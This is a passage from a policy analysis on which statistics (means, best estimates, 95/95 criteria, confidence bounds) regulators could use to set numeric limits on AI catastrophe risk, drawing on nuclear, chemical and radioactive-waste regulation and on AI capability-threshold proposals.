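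The 1.6% is also inconsistent with Froolow's distribution. According to another reader, the simulation gave a 7.6% chance of a risk above 35%. Those cases alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%, to the probability of catastrophe.

A third reader, who worked for the fund's parent organisation, explained the difference with a bet. Suppose the chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, with equal probability, and the bet pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss. The mean chance is 25%, so the bet gains $5 on average. The geometric mean of odds gives about 9%, and anyone relying on it would turn the bet down. The reader still thought geometric averaging was reasonable for pooling experts' answers on each step, as long as the analyst then took the mean over the remaining uncertainty.

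Froolow replied that no single average was adequate and that the spread of the results mattered more. A homeowner whose house has a 10% yearly risk of fire might buy expensive insurance. But if one bad electrician wired some of the houses in the area, so that the risk is either 50% or 1%, the homeowner should first find out who did the wiring. This is a good reason to fund research into which kind of world we live in, but it doesn't help a regulator who has to decide before the research is finished. Until then, the house's fire risk is still the average.

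The simulation also wrongly assumed that answers to different steps were independent, when people who are pessimistic about one step are often pessimistic about others. Suppose there are two steps, and half the respondents answer 90% to both while the other half answer 10% to both. Multiplying each person's answers gives 81% or 1%, with a mean of 41%. Mixing answers at random across respondents lowers the mean to 25%. Froolow acknowledged that the method was very sensitive to such correlations but thought the conclusion would still hold. *What are the odds?* (2025) makes a similar point about safeguards, that four layers of protection might amount to only two if some depend on others.

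Extreme answers also had a large effect. When Froolow removed the lowest 10% of estimates, about four per step, the headline figure rose from 1.6% to around 7%. Other readers objected that the model multiplies the probabilities of six steps along a single path. If there are several paths to catastrophe, their probabilities add up. One reader showed that multiplying six random numbers between 10% and 90% typically gives about 1.5%, so a low figure from such a model is weak evidence that the risk is low.

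The most important objection for regulators is that any median of an uncertain risk can depend on how an analyst describes that risk. Suppose there is a 10% chance of drawing a dangerous ball from a series of urns. An analyst can describe this as an even chance of a 9.9% or a 10.1% risk, or as a 10% chance of a 99.1% risk and a 90% chance of a 0.1% risk. The mean is 10% either way, but the median is about 10% under the first description and 0.1% under the second.

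An AI developer could do the same with its risk estimate. If it reports a yearly risk of one in 1,000, both the mean and the median exceed a limit of one in 10,000. It could instead report a 1% chance that its model has a hidden flaw that would make the yearly risk 10%, and a 99% chance of no risk. The chance of a catastrophe next year is still one in 1,000, so the mean still exceeds the limit, but the median is now zero.

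## What does a "best estimate" leave out?

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) asks operators for a best estimate instead of a mean or a median, and its inspectors compare the result with an upper and a lower level. For the yearly risk that accidents at a plant kill a given person, the levels are one in 10,000 and one in a million. For accidents that kill at least 100 people, they are one in 100,000 and one in 10 million. ONR regards a risk above the upper level as unacceptable. Below the lower level, inspectors stop pressing for improvements, provided the estimate is credible. ONR used to call the lower level an objective. Its draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) renames it the "regulatory focus level", which inspectors should not treat as a target.

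Under the draft, "Best estimate methods should be used to calculate frequencies", but operators may make "reasonably conservative assumptions" where that is not practicable. ONR's *Use of probabilistic safety analysis (PSA) and probabilistic insights* (2024), a guide for inspectors, describes a best-estimate analysis as the most realistic one that the model and the analysts' knowledge allow, "without any deliberate bias being introduced". (Probabilistic safety analysis is the British name for probabilistic risk assessment.) The guide permits some conservatism in the data where uncertainty is high, to avoid "unjustifiable optimism".

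The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates most other workplaces, calls this mixture a "cautious best estimate". When HSE advises on building homes near chemical plants, it uses realistic assumptions where it can justify them and leans towards overestimating the risk where it cannot.

ONR wants realistic figures because its levels are based on records of industrial accidents, and a deliberately pessimistic estimate would not be comparable with those. This is a good argument against pessimism, but it supports using the mean. An accident record is an average over safe and dangerous workplaces, so the comparable figure for a plant is also an average, as with the NRC's safety goals.

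### Why a best estimate can fall below the mean

The British definition does not specify which value of an uncertain input is the best estimate. An analyst could enter the mean, the median or the most likely value without deliberate bias. For a lognormal estimate with an error factor of 10, the mean is 2.7 times the median and 19 times the most likely value.

The gap is largest for events that have never happened. After 40 developer-years without an AI catastrophe, analysts who start by treating every annual rate as equally likely get a mean of about 2.5% and a most likely rate of zero. ONR's warning about unjustifiable optimism would presumably rule out zero, but it does not specify which value to use instead.

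Multiplying inputs together widens the gap. In the earlier example of two valves that share one unknown failure rate, multiplying the means gave one in a million, when the correct mean was about seven in a million. The error arises because, for an uncertain rate X, the average of the square exceeds the square of the average:

mean of X² = (mean of X)² + variance of X.

The shortfall in that example, where the rate was lognormal with an error factor of 10, is larger still if the analyst enters something lower than the mean:

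| Value entered for each valve | Size | Result for both valves | Shortfall against the correct mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 7 times |
| Median | 1 in 2,700 | 1 in 7 million | 50 times |
| Most likely value | 1 in 19,000 | 1 in 360 million | 2,500 times |

Nuclear analysts call this effect the state-of-knowledge correlation, and George Apostolakis and Stan Kaplan described it in 1981. The valves may fail independently of each other, but analysts are uncertain about the failure rate that applies to both. In a common cause failure, by contrast, a single event, such as a flood, disables both valves. A simulation accounts for the state-of-knowledge correlation only if it draws one failure rate per run and uses it for both valves.

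For k identical valves, the correct mean exceeds the product of the means by a factor of

exp(k(k − 1)σ²/2).

With two valves and an error factor of 3, the shortfall is a factor of about 1.6, which most regulators could accept. With three valves and an error factor of 10, it is more than 300. Best estimates therefore work tolerably for equipment with long test records but badly for systems that rely on several copies of a poorly understood component.

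### What the legal duty catches

British regulators do not expect the best estimate to account for all of this. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". Regulators usually describe this as reducing risk to a level as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP. Since a Court of Appeal ruling in 1949, this has meant that an employer may skip a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

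The duty applies at every level of risk. An operator whose best estimate is far below one in a million must still take a cheap precaution, so underestimating the risk does not excuse the operator from taking it. The two levels, by contrast, have no legal status of their own. An old plant whose risk is above the upper level may keep running if the operator shows that it has no reasonably practicable way to reduce the risk in the short term, though inspectors should then seek a plan to reduce it later.

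It also helps that operators carry out a separate design basis analysis, which uses pessimistic assumptions to check that the plant can withstand a list of faults. Safety Case Forum's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), a British industry guide, says this analysis requires conservatism, which it describes as "being on the safe side". Where knowledge of a risk is uncertain, ONR also lets inspectors concentrate on the hazard (how bad an accident would be) instead of its probability.

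However, the estimate can still matter under the ALARP test. Suppose a plant calls on its two valves once a year, and an accident costing £10 billion follows if both fail. A third valve of a different make would cost £2 million and almost eliminate the risk for 40 years. If the chance of a double failure is one in a million, the third valve prevents an expected loss of about £400,000, and the operator can argue that a cost five times as high is grossly disproportionate. If the chance is seven in a million, the valve prevents an expected loss of £2.8 million, which is more than its cost. Ignoring the state-of-knowledge correlation would therefore hide the case for buying it.

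Designers also cite low estimates as evidence that they have met the duty. EDF Energy's *Pre-Construction Safety Report* for a new British reactor design compares calculated risks with the lower levels to support its ALARP argument.

For reactors, the ALARP duty doesn't depend on the estimate alone, because inspectors can also compare a plant with decades of established good practice. An AI regulator would have less to compare with. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find no stable scientific consensus and warn that emerging safety practices often fit poorly with established risk management. If a regulator imposed the duty on AI developers now, disputes about whether a safeguard was worth its cost would depend mostly on the risk estimate, the figure the duty was supposed to back up.

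### Other countries

Few nuclear regulators name a compliance statistic. Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp (2026), in *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment*, summarise a survey by the intergovernmental OECD Nuclear Energy Agency. They list core damage criteria for 20 countries and economies, set by regulators, legislators or plant owners. The criteria, some of them limits and others objectives, range from one in 10,000 to one in a million per reactor-year. The lists give no general rule on whether to compare these criteria with a mean, a median or a point estimate, which is calculated from one value for each input.

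Staff of the Canadian nuclear regulator label both the safety goals and the plants' results as mean values in Rzentkowski, Akl and Yalaoui (2013), *Application of Probabilistic Safety Goals to Regulation of Nuclear Power Plants*. Several other countries have adopted the criteria for changes to a plant in the NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174, and those criteria apply to means.

| Country | Core damage criterion, per reactor-year | Statistic |
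|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 in 10,000 (objective) | Mean |
| Canada | 1 in 10,000 for existing plants, 1 in 100,000 for new ones | Mean, in the regulator's 2013 paper |
| Mexico, Taiwan | 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 (limits) | Mean for plant changes, through the US guide; otherwise not named |
| Britain | None; levels for deaths and radiation doses instead | Best estimate |
| Switzerland | 1 in 10,000 (limit in law) | "Average" in the rule for plant changes, without a definition |
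| India, Netherlands | 1 in a million (limits) | Not named |
| Finland, Hungary, Japan | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Not named |
| Belgium, Germany | None | – |

The Swiss "average" could be taken over the uncertainty about the rate or over the plant's changing condition during the year. If a country doesn't specify a statistic, a point estimate is permissible by default.

This omission has done less harm than it could have because most countries don't enforce the numbers strictly. *Challenges in the Application of Probabilistic Safety Goals for Nuclear Power Plants* (Holmberg and Knochenhauer, 2009) found that most countries used the numbers as targets or indicators, while Finland, the Netherlands and Switzerland applied strict criteria to new plants. Holmberg and Knochenhauer thought uncertainty made it hard to demonstrate compliance with any probabilistic criterion. An AI law that made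 the number binding would need to be more precise than most nuclear rules.

Even if a limit specifies the mean, the estimate of total risk can still be incomplete, because the mean covers only the accidents in the model. The Canadian results, for example, covered only accidents that begin inside the plant. Rzentkowski and colleagues warned that earthquakes or fires could in some cases contribute as much or more.

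Such gaps usually make estimates too low. Holmberg and Knochenhauer report that calculated risks change a great deal, mostly upward, as analysts widen the scope, update the data and add detail. ONR lists typical omissions: some models cover only full-power operation, omit routine maintenance or leave out faults that give operators more than 24 hours to respond. But most models also leave out repairs, which makes the estimate too high. The first risk models for AI will probably leave out more than these do, so a regulator should expect the early estimates to rise.

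### One unknown behind every step

The state-of-knowledge correlation matters more for AI than for valves because one uncertain quantity, the model's capability, can affect every step of an attack. A model that is better than expected at planning a biological attack is probably also better than expected at solving laboratory problems and evading detection.

Suppose an attack needs four steps to succeed, and analysts think there is an 80% chance that a model is weak and a 20% chance that it is strong:

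| | Weak model (80%) | Strong model (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that each step succeeds | 10% | 60% | 20% |
| Chance that all four succeed | 0.01% | 13% | 2.6% |

Multiplying the four steps' averages gives 20% to the fourth power, or 0.16%. The correct average is 2.6%, about 16 times as high, because nearly all the risk comes from the case where all four steps are easy.

If a capable group attempts such an attack once every 20 years on average, multiplying the averages gives a yearly risk of 0.00008, which is below a limit of 0.0001. The correct mean, based on the same beliefs about the model, is 0.0013, or 13 times the limit. An analyst with those same beliefs who entered only the most realistic case, a weak model, would get 0.000005, one-twentieth of the limit.

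Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each step to a different assessor so that nobody can control the result, but doing so could cause this error. Each assessor would report an average of 20%, and nobody would see that the four probabilities rise and fall together. The regulator could avoid this by defining the capability levels first and asking every assessor for a probability at each level. Froolow's simulation had a related flaw because it mixed different people's answers to the six steps.

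Analysts who do not know how closely the steps are linked can still put bounds on the mean. An attack cannot succeed more often than its least likely step, so the mean in this example cannot exceed 20%. If the steps tend to rise and fall together, it also cannot be below 0.16%. The upper bound is 125 times the lower one, and a developer who reports only the lower bound has assumed that the steps are not linked.

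One advantage of a shared unknown is that a single good test can settle all the steps. The yearly risk would fall to 0.000005 if testing showed that the model was weak, and would be 0.0065, or 65 times the limit, if it showed that the model was strong. But there may be no such test. Ziosi and colleagues point out that a frontier model's capabilities depend on how people prompt it, which tools they connect to it and how it interacts with other systems.

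### Easy to check and easy to shade

A best estimate is simple, and outsiders can check it line by line. A critic who thinks a step has a 30% chance of success instead of 10% can redo the multiplication. To challenge the mean of a simulation, the critic may have to argue about the shape of a probability distribution, which Callan thought analysts chose arbitrarily. Its realistic inputs also make safeguards easier to compare, because pessimism about one step can make a safeguard at that step look more valuable than it is.

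The same simplicity lets an analyst choose favourable inputs. Suppose a risk model multiplies five inputs, and the analyst can defend two values for each, one double the other. Choosing the lower value every time gives a result 32 times smaller than choosing the higher, although a critic would find each input reasonable on its own. The choice matters most for new designs. Holmberg and Knochenhauer call the choice of generic data critical for a reactor with no operating record, and a new AI model is in the same position.

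A developer could, for instance, enter zero for the help that AI gives novices trying to make a virus, citing the laboratory trial in which people with AI models from mid-2025 did no better than people with only the internet. Zero was a realistic input for those models. Whether it is realistic for a model released a year later is a matter of judgement, and the developer benefits if the answer is yes.

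Binding limits make this worse. According to Holmberg and Knochenhauer, one perceived reason to avoid strict goals is that people may concentrate on meeting the goal instead of assessing the plant with an open mind. To meet it, they also have to remove unnecessary conservatism from their models. That makes a model more realistic if the conservatism was unnecessary, but analysts under pressure to pass will look harder for excess caution than for excess optimism.

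A regulator could remove some of developers' discretion by requiring them to enter the mean of every input, list the inputs that depend on the same unknown, and average over those inputs jointly. The result would be the mean of the modelled risk, and developers would have to estimate distributions that they can skip when reporting a best estimate.

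## Could a developer be asked to show safety with 95% confidence?

A regulator that distrusts best estimates might ask developers to show "with 95% confidence" that a risk is low enough. Engineers and statisticians use that phrase for three different tests. Suppose a developer wants to show that a filter stops its AI model from helping people make biological weapons.

- The developer could report the 95th percentile of its analysts' beliefs, say a failure rate of 2%. The analysts could reach this figure without running any tests.
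- It could calculate a confidence bound from trials. Suppose testers send 150 dangerous requests and the filter stops them all. By the 3/n rule, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 2%. Nobody's beliefs enter the calculation. The 95% describes the method: testers who always calculate bounds this way will be right at least 19 times out of 20.
- It could meet a 95/95 criterion. Experts score how useful each response would be to an attacker, and the regulator sets a maximum score. The developer then shows, with 95% confidence, that at least 95% of responses stay below the maximum.

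Mixing these up can change a rule a great deal. The regulator can combine either of the first two with any limit, such as a failure rate of 2% or 0.01%. A 95/95 criterion fixes the limit at 5%, so it would accept a filter that gives dangerous help in one response out of 20.

### Cooling a reactor after a pipe breaks

Nuclear engineers know the 95/95 criterion from the rules on emergency cooling. If a large pipe breaks, a reactor loses its cooling water, and pumps must refill the core before the fuel overheats. Nobody can test this on a full-size power plant, so operators calculate what would happen. *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, caps the calculated temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel at 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C). Well above that, the metal reacts quickly with steam, which makes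 it brittle and generates more heat. The rule also limits how much of the metal may oxidise and how much hydrogen the reaction may produce.

When US regulators issued the rule in January 1974, they dealt with uncertainty by requiring pessimistic assumptions, which they set out in Appendix K. Operators had to assume, for instance, that the reactor was running at 2% above its licensed power when the pipe broke, and that radioactive decay in the fuel gave off 20% more heat than the standard figure. An operator did one calculation for each type of break and compared the highest temperature with the limit. Nobody had to work out how much caution the assumptions added in total.

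Later experiments, including deliberate loss-of-coolant tests in a small reactor in Idaho, showed that real temperatures would be much lower. In September 1988 the NRC therefore added a second way to comply. An operator may use a model that "realistically describes" the reactor if it checks the model against experiments and estimates the uncertainty in the results. It must then show "a high level of probability that the criteria would not be exceeded". As of July 2026, the regulations still let operators choose either this route or Appendix K.

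The rule does not define "high". In a 1989 guide, the NRC's staff accepted 95%, mainly because engineers already used that level for similar calculations. The demand for 95% confidence arose because simulating one accident took so long that operators could run only a few dozen or a few hundred simulations, and a small sample can easily miss the hottest outcomes.

### Why 59 runs are enough

The usual solution is a result that the American statistician Samuel Wilks published in 1941. Let T be the temperature that 95% of all possible outcomes stay below. One run with randomly drawn inputs has a 95% chance of ending below T, and n independent runs have a chance of 0.95^n of all ending below T. That chance first falls under 5% at 59 runs:

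0.95^58 = 0.051, 0.95^59 = 0.048.

The hottest of 59 runs has a better than 95% chance of being at or above the 95th percentile of possible temperatures. If that run stays below 2,200 °F, the operator can claim with 95% confidence that at least 95% of possible outcomes would too.

The result holds for any shape of distribution, and the number of runs needed is the same for five uncertain inputs as for 500. The test can also cover all the cooling limits at once if a run counts as a failure when it breaks any of them.

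However, this test often fails good designs. If 99% of a plant's possible outcomes are within the limits, there is still a 45% chance that at least one of the 59 runs falls outside them. An operator that plans 93 runs can tolerate one failure and make the same claim, which raises this plant's chance of passing from 55% to 76%. But the operator has to choose the number of runs beforehand, because repeated attempts raise the chance of passing. If an operator whose plant is exactly at the 95% boundary could run batches of 59 until one passed, it would have a 39% chance of passing within ten batches.

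### What the runs take for granted

Wilks' proof addresses only sampling error and assumes the simulation is correct. All 59 runs use the same computer code and input distributions. If the code incorrectly models how steam cools the fuel, or if analysts made one of the distributions too narrow, every run shares the mistake and the 95% confidence does not account for it.

The cooling rule deals with some of this separately. Besides comparing the code with experiments, operators must report changes to it and errors in it at least once a year. They must report within 30 days if these shift the calculated temperature by more than 50 °F in total. Increases and decreases do not cancel out, so errors of +30 °F and −30 °F count as 60 °F. An AI regulator could copy this, because a risk model that needs repeated corrections in both directions is unreliable even if the final estimate barely moves.

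A developer could apply the 95/95 criterion to the output of its risk model, but the confidence requirement would add almost nothing. A computer can multiply a few uncertain probabilities in a fraction of a second, so the developer can draw a million samples instead of 59. With that many samples, the test becomes a comparison between the limit and the 95th percentile of the analysts' beliefs.

Applying the criterion to real tests is more informative, but Wilks' result requires random draws from the outcomes that will occur in use. Attackers don't choose requests at random, because they look for ones that work and share them. Even if each attempt were random, an attacker who tried 59 times against a filter with a 5% failure rate would have a 95% chance of getting through at least once, by the same calculation that makes 59 runs enough for the reactor.

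The cooling criterion's 5% tolerance also applies only after a pipe has broken. If a large break happened once in 100,000 reactor-years, the chance of overheating from that cause would be at most about one in 2 million per reactor-year. An AI law that applied 95/95 to years of operation would require only 95% of years to be free of catastrophe, which would permit one catastrophe every 20 years.

### Confidence about a mean

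The EPA attaches the 95% to a different quantity in its rule for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP), an underground store in New Mexico for radioactive waste from the nuclear weapons programme. Over 10,000 years, the chance of releasing more than one unit of radioactivity must not exceed 10%, and the chance of releasing more than ten units must not exceed 0.1%. (The size of a unit depends on how much waste the store holds.)

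The Department of Energy's *Compliance Recertification Application 2014 for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (2014) explains how the operator checks this. A computer draws one value for each of more than 50 uncertain quantities, such as how easily the waste dissolves, and simulates 10,000 possible futures with those values. These simulations produce a curve that gives the probability of exceeding each size of release. The operator repeats the process to produce 300 curves. Each curve therefore reflects aleatory uncertainty, and the differences between curves reflect epistemic uncertainty.

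The EPA's rule requires "at least a 95 percent level of statistical confidence" that the mean of the curves meets the limits. The operator calculates this confidence by dividing the 300 curves into three batches of 100 and comparing the batch averages. It therefore reflects only whether 300 curves are enough to estimate the mean precisely. Running more simulations narrows the interval without adding any knowledge about the salt beds or the waste. An AI developer could meet the same requirement by running its own risk model for longer.

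The rule also requires enough curves for the highest one to exceed the 99th percentile with 95% probability. This is Wilks' calculation again, with 0.99 in place of 0.95. The Department of Energy's original application gave the minimum as 298, but 0.99^298 is slightly above 5%, so the strict minimum is 299.

In the calculations for the 2009 renewal, one of the 300 curves exceeded the 10% limit. The EPA concluded that this did not affect compliance, because compliance depends on the mean. The 95th percentile of the curves would also have met the limit, but the store would have failed a rule in Wilks' form, which requires even the worst of the 300 to pass. The curve that exceeded the limit came partly from a calculation that overstated the amount of brine carrying waste to the surface.

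In the same calculations, the mean release at the 0.1% level was 1.1 units and the 90th percentile was 1.0, so a few curves with high releases had pulled the mean above nine-tenths of them. This did not affect compliance, because the upper confidence limit on the mean was 1.77 units and the EPA allows ten. In each of the five assessments the Department of Energy tabulates up to 2009, the upper confidence limit was less than a fifth of the regulatory limit. WIPP therefore provides no evidence about how the statistic would work in a close case.

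Another section of the rule, as reprinted by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller, requires 95% confidence that both the mean and the median of the estimated radiation doses meet the limit. The higher of the two determines compliance, so the operator cannot choose the more favourable one.

### Means for the verdict, percentiles for attention

Designers of advanced reactors use both kinds of statistic. NEI 18-04, a 2019 guide from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the US industry's trade association, tells them how to sort possible accidents by yearly frequency and by the radiation dose at the edge of the site. The more frequent an accident, the smaller the dose it is allowed to cause. The NRC's *NUREG-1860* explored a similar frequency-dose curve in 2007 as a basis for licensing future plants, and the NRC endorsed the industry guide in 2020.

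Designers compare each accident's mean frequency and mean dose with the curve, and calculate the 5th and 95th percentiles. If the range of frequencies crosses from one category into another, they check the accident against the requirements for both. They also use the 95th percentiles to help decide which accidents need closer attention. They analyze a separate set of accidents pessimistically, assuming that only the most reliable equipment works.

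This is close to the combined test that Callan offered the NRC's commissioners, but here the upper percentile mostly determines how much work the designer must do. Under this approach, an AI developer whose risk estimate had a mean of 0.00005 and a 95th percentile of 0.0002 would meet a limit of 0.0001, but would have to explain what could put the risk above it. A developer with the same mean and a narrower range could skip that explanation.

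The NRC has since written an optional new licensing framework, 10 CFR Part 53, which took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. It requires a probabilistic risk assessment or another systematic evaluation of risk. For the accidents a plant must be designed to withstand, the analysis must "conservatively demonstrate compliance", in the words of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Analysis requirements*.

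For other events, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents* calls for risk metrics that satisfy objectives "acceptable to" the NRC. Neither section names a mean or a percentile. Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, points out that applicants propose both the metrics and the objectives. In August 2026 the NRC published a draft guide, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), on approaches its staff would accept, and took comments until 21 September. The agency with the longest experience of numeric risk limits has therefore left the compliance statistic out of its newest rule and is settling such details in guidance.

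The framework may change again soon, because in July the NRC proposed a wider overhaul that would also amend Part 53. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* quotes the agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, as saying the overhaul would remove "unnecessary conservatism".

### Pessimism multiplied by pessimism

Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser made the classic case against such conservatism in *The Perils of Prudence* (1986). Assessors of toxic chemicals picked a cautious value for each step of a calculation and multiplied the values together. The resulting estimates were more cautious than anyone intended, and by different amounts for different chemicals, so regulators who used them to rank dangers spent money on the wrong dangers.

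Suppose an AI regulator compares two risks. Risk A depends on one uncertain quantity, and risk B on five independent ones. Each quantity is lognormal with an error factor of 3.

| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Median, per year | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |
| Mean | 0.00012 | 0.00003 |
| 95th percentile of the risk | 0.0003 | 0.00012 |
| Product of the inputs' 95th percentiles | 0.0003 | 0.0024 |

On average, risk A does about four times as much damage as risk B. But a regulator who asked for the 95th percentile of every input would estimate risk B to be eight times as high as risk A and direct the safety budget to risk B. The resulting estimate for risk B, 0.0024, is far above its 95th percentile. By the analysts' own beliefs, the chance that risk B is that high is about one in 8,500.

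The regulator can avoid most of this by asking for the 95th percentile of the final result, which a simulation provides. Risk A then comes out ahead, as it should. The objection is also weaker where the inputs depend on the same unknown. If all five inputs of risk B rose and fell exactly together, multiplying their 95th percentiles would give the correct 95th percentile. The steps of an AI-assisted attack may be linked through the model's capability, so multiplying pessimistic values would exaggerate the risk less than it would for independent pieces of equipment. The difference depends on how strong the links are, which analysts would have to estimate anyway to calculate the mean.

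### What lies above the percentile

A percentile can instead be too lenient when most of the risk comes from an unlikely case. Suppose analysts give a 96% chance that a model's yearly risk of catastrophe is one in a million and a 4% chance that it is 10%. The 95th percentile is one in a million, or a hundredth of a limit of 0.0001. The mean is about 0.04 × 0.1 = 0.004, or 40 times the limit.

If the analysts raised the 4% to 6%, the mean would go from 0.004 to 0.006, but the 95th percentile would jump from one in a million to one in ten. The verdict would then depend on whether a small, poorly supported probability is just below or just above 5%, and the developer would know it needs to be below. A percentile also ignores how large the values above it are, so in the original example the 95th percentile would still be one in a million if the 10% were 90%.

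The 95/95 criterion has the same gap, since it restricts how often outcomes may exceed the limit but not by how much. Reactor regulators can accept this because the containment building and other protections back up the cooling system. A developer could use the criterion for one safeguard among several, but it would be a poor test of whether a model might cause a catastrophe.

### A trigger based on a lower bound

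One proposal for AI already uses the confidence bound from trials. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose that companies share minimum capability thresholds that outsiders can check. Their lowest threshold for cyberattacks uses TLO, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. A company would have to strengthen its safeguards once its model can complete the whole attack. The number of test runs, the test set-up and the computing budget would all be fixed in advance, with the budget set at 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model processes).

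No model had completed the attack before 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, both released in April, were the first to do so. GPT-5.5 completed it in two out of ten trials. Claude Mythos Preview completed it in three out of ten at first and six out of ten in a later evaluation. OpenAI tightened its safeguards under its own framework, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold. Anterola and colleagues argue that a common trigger would have required both companies to act at the same time.

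To keep "a single noisy draw" from deciding the matter, they state the trigger in terms of a Clopper–Pearson lower bound, which must exceed zero. The Clopper–Pearson interval is a standard confidence interval for a success rate. Its lower end is the rate at which the observed number of successes, or more, would have only a 2.5% chance of occurring. For one success in n trials, the lower end p satisfies

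1 − (1 − p)^n = 0.025, so p = 1 − 0.975^(1/n).

With one success, the lower bound p is 0.25% for ten trials and 0.0025% for 1,000. It is never zero, because 0.975^(1/n) is always less than one. With no successes, the lower bound is exactly zero. For any number of trials and any level of confidence, the lower bound therefore exceeds zero if and only if the model succeeded at least once, so a single lucky run or scoring error still sets off the trigger.

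The trigger can be defended on other grounds. One genuine completion proves that the model can carry out the attack, and Anterola and colleagues chose a yes-or-no condition because companies would find it harder to dispute than a cut-off such as 5%. A regulator could write "one completion" and drop the interval. But the rule would then get stricter as the number of trials increased. A model with a 1% success rate would have about a 10% chance of setting off the trigger in ten trials and a 63% chance in 100.

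Filtering out noise requires a threshold above zero. The table shows what ten trials can establish if the regulator uses 5%.

| Completions in ten trials | 95% interval for the success rate | Lower end above zero | Lower end above 5% | Upper end below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 31% | No | No | No |
| 1 | 0.3% to 45% | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | 2.5% to 56% | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | 7% to 65% | Yes | Yes | No |
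| 6 | 26% to 88% | Yes | Yes | No |

With a threshold of 5%, Mythos Preview would still set off the trigger but GPT-5.5 would not.

### Who has to prove what

No result in the table has an upper end below 5%, so ten trials could never show that a model is below that level. Yet Anterola and colleagues list success rates of under 5% for three models that had no completions in ten or 15 trials. Ten failures in ten trials are compatible with a success rate of up to 31%. Showing that the rate is below 5% would take 72 failures in a row, or 59 if the regulator puts the whole 5% chance of error on the upper side. The 59 is Wilks' number again, because the question is still whether at least 95% of all possible runs stay on the safe side.

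A rule that turns safeguards on when the lower confidence bound on risk passes a threshold puts the burden of proof on whoever suspects danger, while a rule that grants permission when the upper bound is below a threshold puts it on the developer. Less testing widens the interval, which makes the first rule more lenient and the second stricter.

In small samples, the first rule may be impossible to trigger. If the threshold were a 50% success rate, a model that completed the attack in all five trials would not trigger the rule, because the lower end of its confidence interval is 48%.

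Anterola and colleagues call their threshold a tripwire, not a rule for releasing models, and they do not claim that a model with no completions is safe. In practice, a company whose model scored zero out of ten would probably carry on as before, so the result would in effect be permission to continue. The score also applies only to the token budget tested. Models got further as their token budget grew, with no sign of levelling off, so a model that fails ten times at 100 million tokens might succeed with more.

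A regulator could use both bounds. It would require safeguards after a single completion and lift them only after, say, 93 fresh trials with no more than one completion, the same test as the reactor operator's 93 runs with one failure. The developer would have to pay for the trials that might get the safeguards lifted. If the regulator used only the trigger, every additional trial would be another chance to set it off, so the developer would do best to run as few as the regulator allows.

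## Should the regulator prescribe the model that produces the number?

If a regulator specifies only a mean, a best estimate or a 95/95 criterion, developers still build the calculation, which gives them a lot of control over the result. Dutch law limits the risk that sites handling dangerous substances can pose to neighbours. It also names the software that companies must use to calculate that risk, which removes most of their control over the result.

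### One method for every site

The limit is a one-in-a-million chance per year that an accident kills a person who stands at a given spot outdoors, unprotected, all day and all year. The spots where the risk equals the limit form a contour around the site. *Toepassingsgebied, uitgangspunten en beperkingen van het Rekenvoorschrift Omgevingsveiligheid en Safeti-NL* (2026) and other publications by RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, explain that planners may not allow new homes, schools or hospitals inside the contour.

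In 2008 the Dutch government made the software package Safeti-NL compulsory, together with a reference manual known as the Bevi manual. Since 2024 a ministerial regulation under the Environment and Planning Act has prescribed Safeti-NL and most parts of a successor manual.

An analyst enters the site's tanks and pipes and picks a weather station. The manual supplies a short list of accidents for each piece of equipment, with a yearly frequency for each accident. A storage tank, for example, can burst at once, empty within ten minutes or leak through a 10 mm hole. The software then calculates, for every spot on the map,

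risk = Σ (frequency of the accident × chance that the harm reaches the spot × chance that it kills a person there).

Analysts may not use other software or substitute their own failure frequencies. They have some freedom only where the manual offers options or does not cover the situation, and they must then justify their choice.

This calculation has no probability distributions, so it has no mean or percentiles to report. The government decided how cautious to be when it chose the inputs. Some inputs make the risk look higher than it is, because a real resident is indoors about 90% of the time and a cloud of flammable gas does not always ignite when it is at its largest. Others could make the risk look lower, such as the assumption that someone stops every leak within 30 minutes, which RIVM is now reviewing. The result is therefore not a mean or any particular percentile of the true risk,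 and "one in a million" is a point on this model's own scale. RIVM considers the method good enough for drawing zones uniformly, but not for predicting what an accident would do at a particular address.

According to RIVM, the government standardised the method so that different analysts would get more similar answers and experts would debate the method once, nationally, instead of in every permit application.

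### Seven teams and one ammonia store

Analysts' results could differ greatly. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports on ASSURANCE, a European project in which seven teams from six countries assessed the same ammonia store. The teams had the same documents and visited the site together. Six teams estimated how often each accident would happen, and the seventh only counted the safety barriers that would have to fail.

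For some accidents, the highest estimate was about 10,000 times the lowest, partly because the teams had understood the plant differently. One team assumed a certain pipe was 5 metres long, while two others assumed 1,500 metres. The coordinators then fixed the lengths, operating hours and number of deliveries, and the teams recalculated. Most of the gaps shrank to a factor of 10 to 100.

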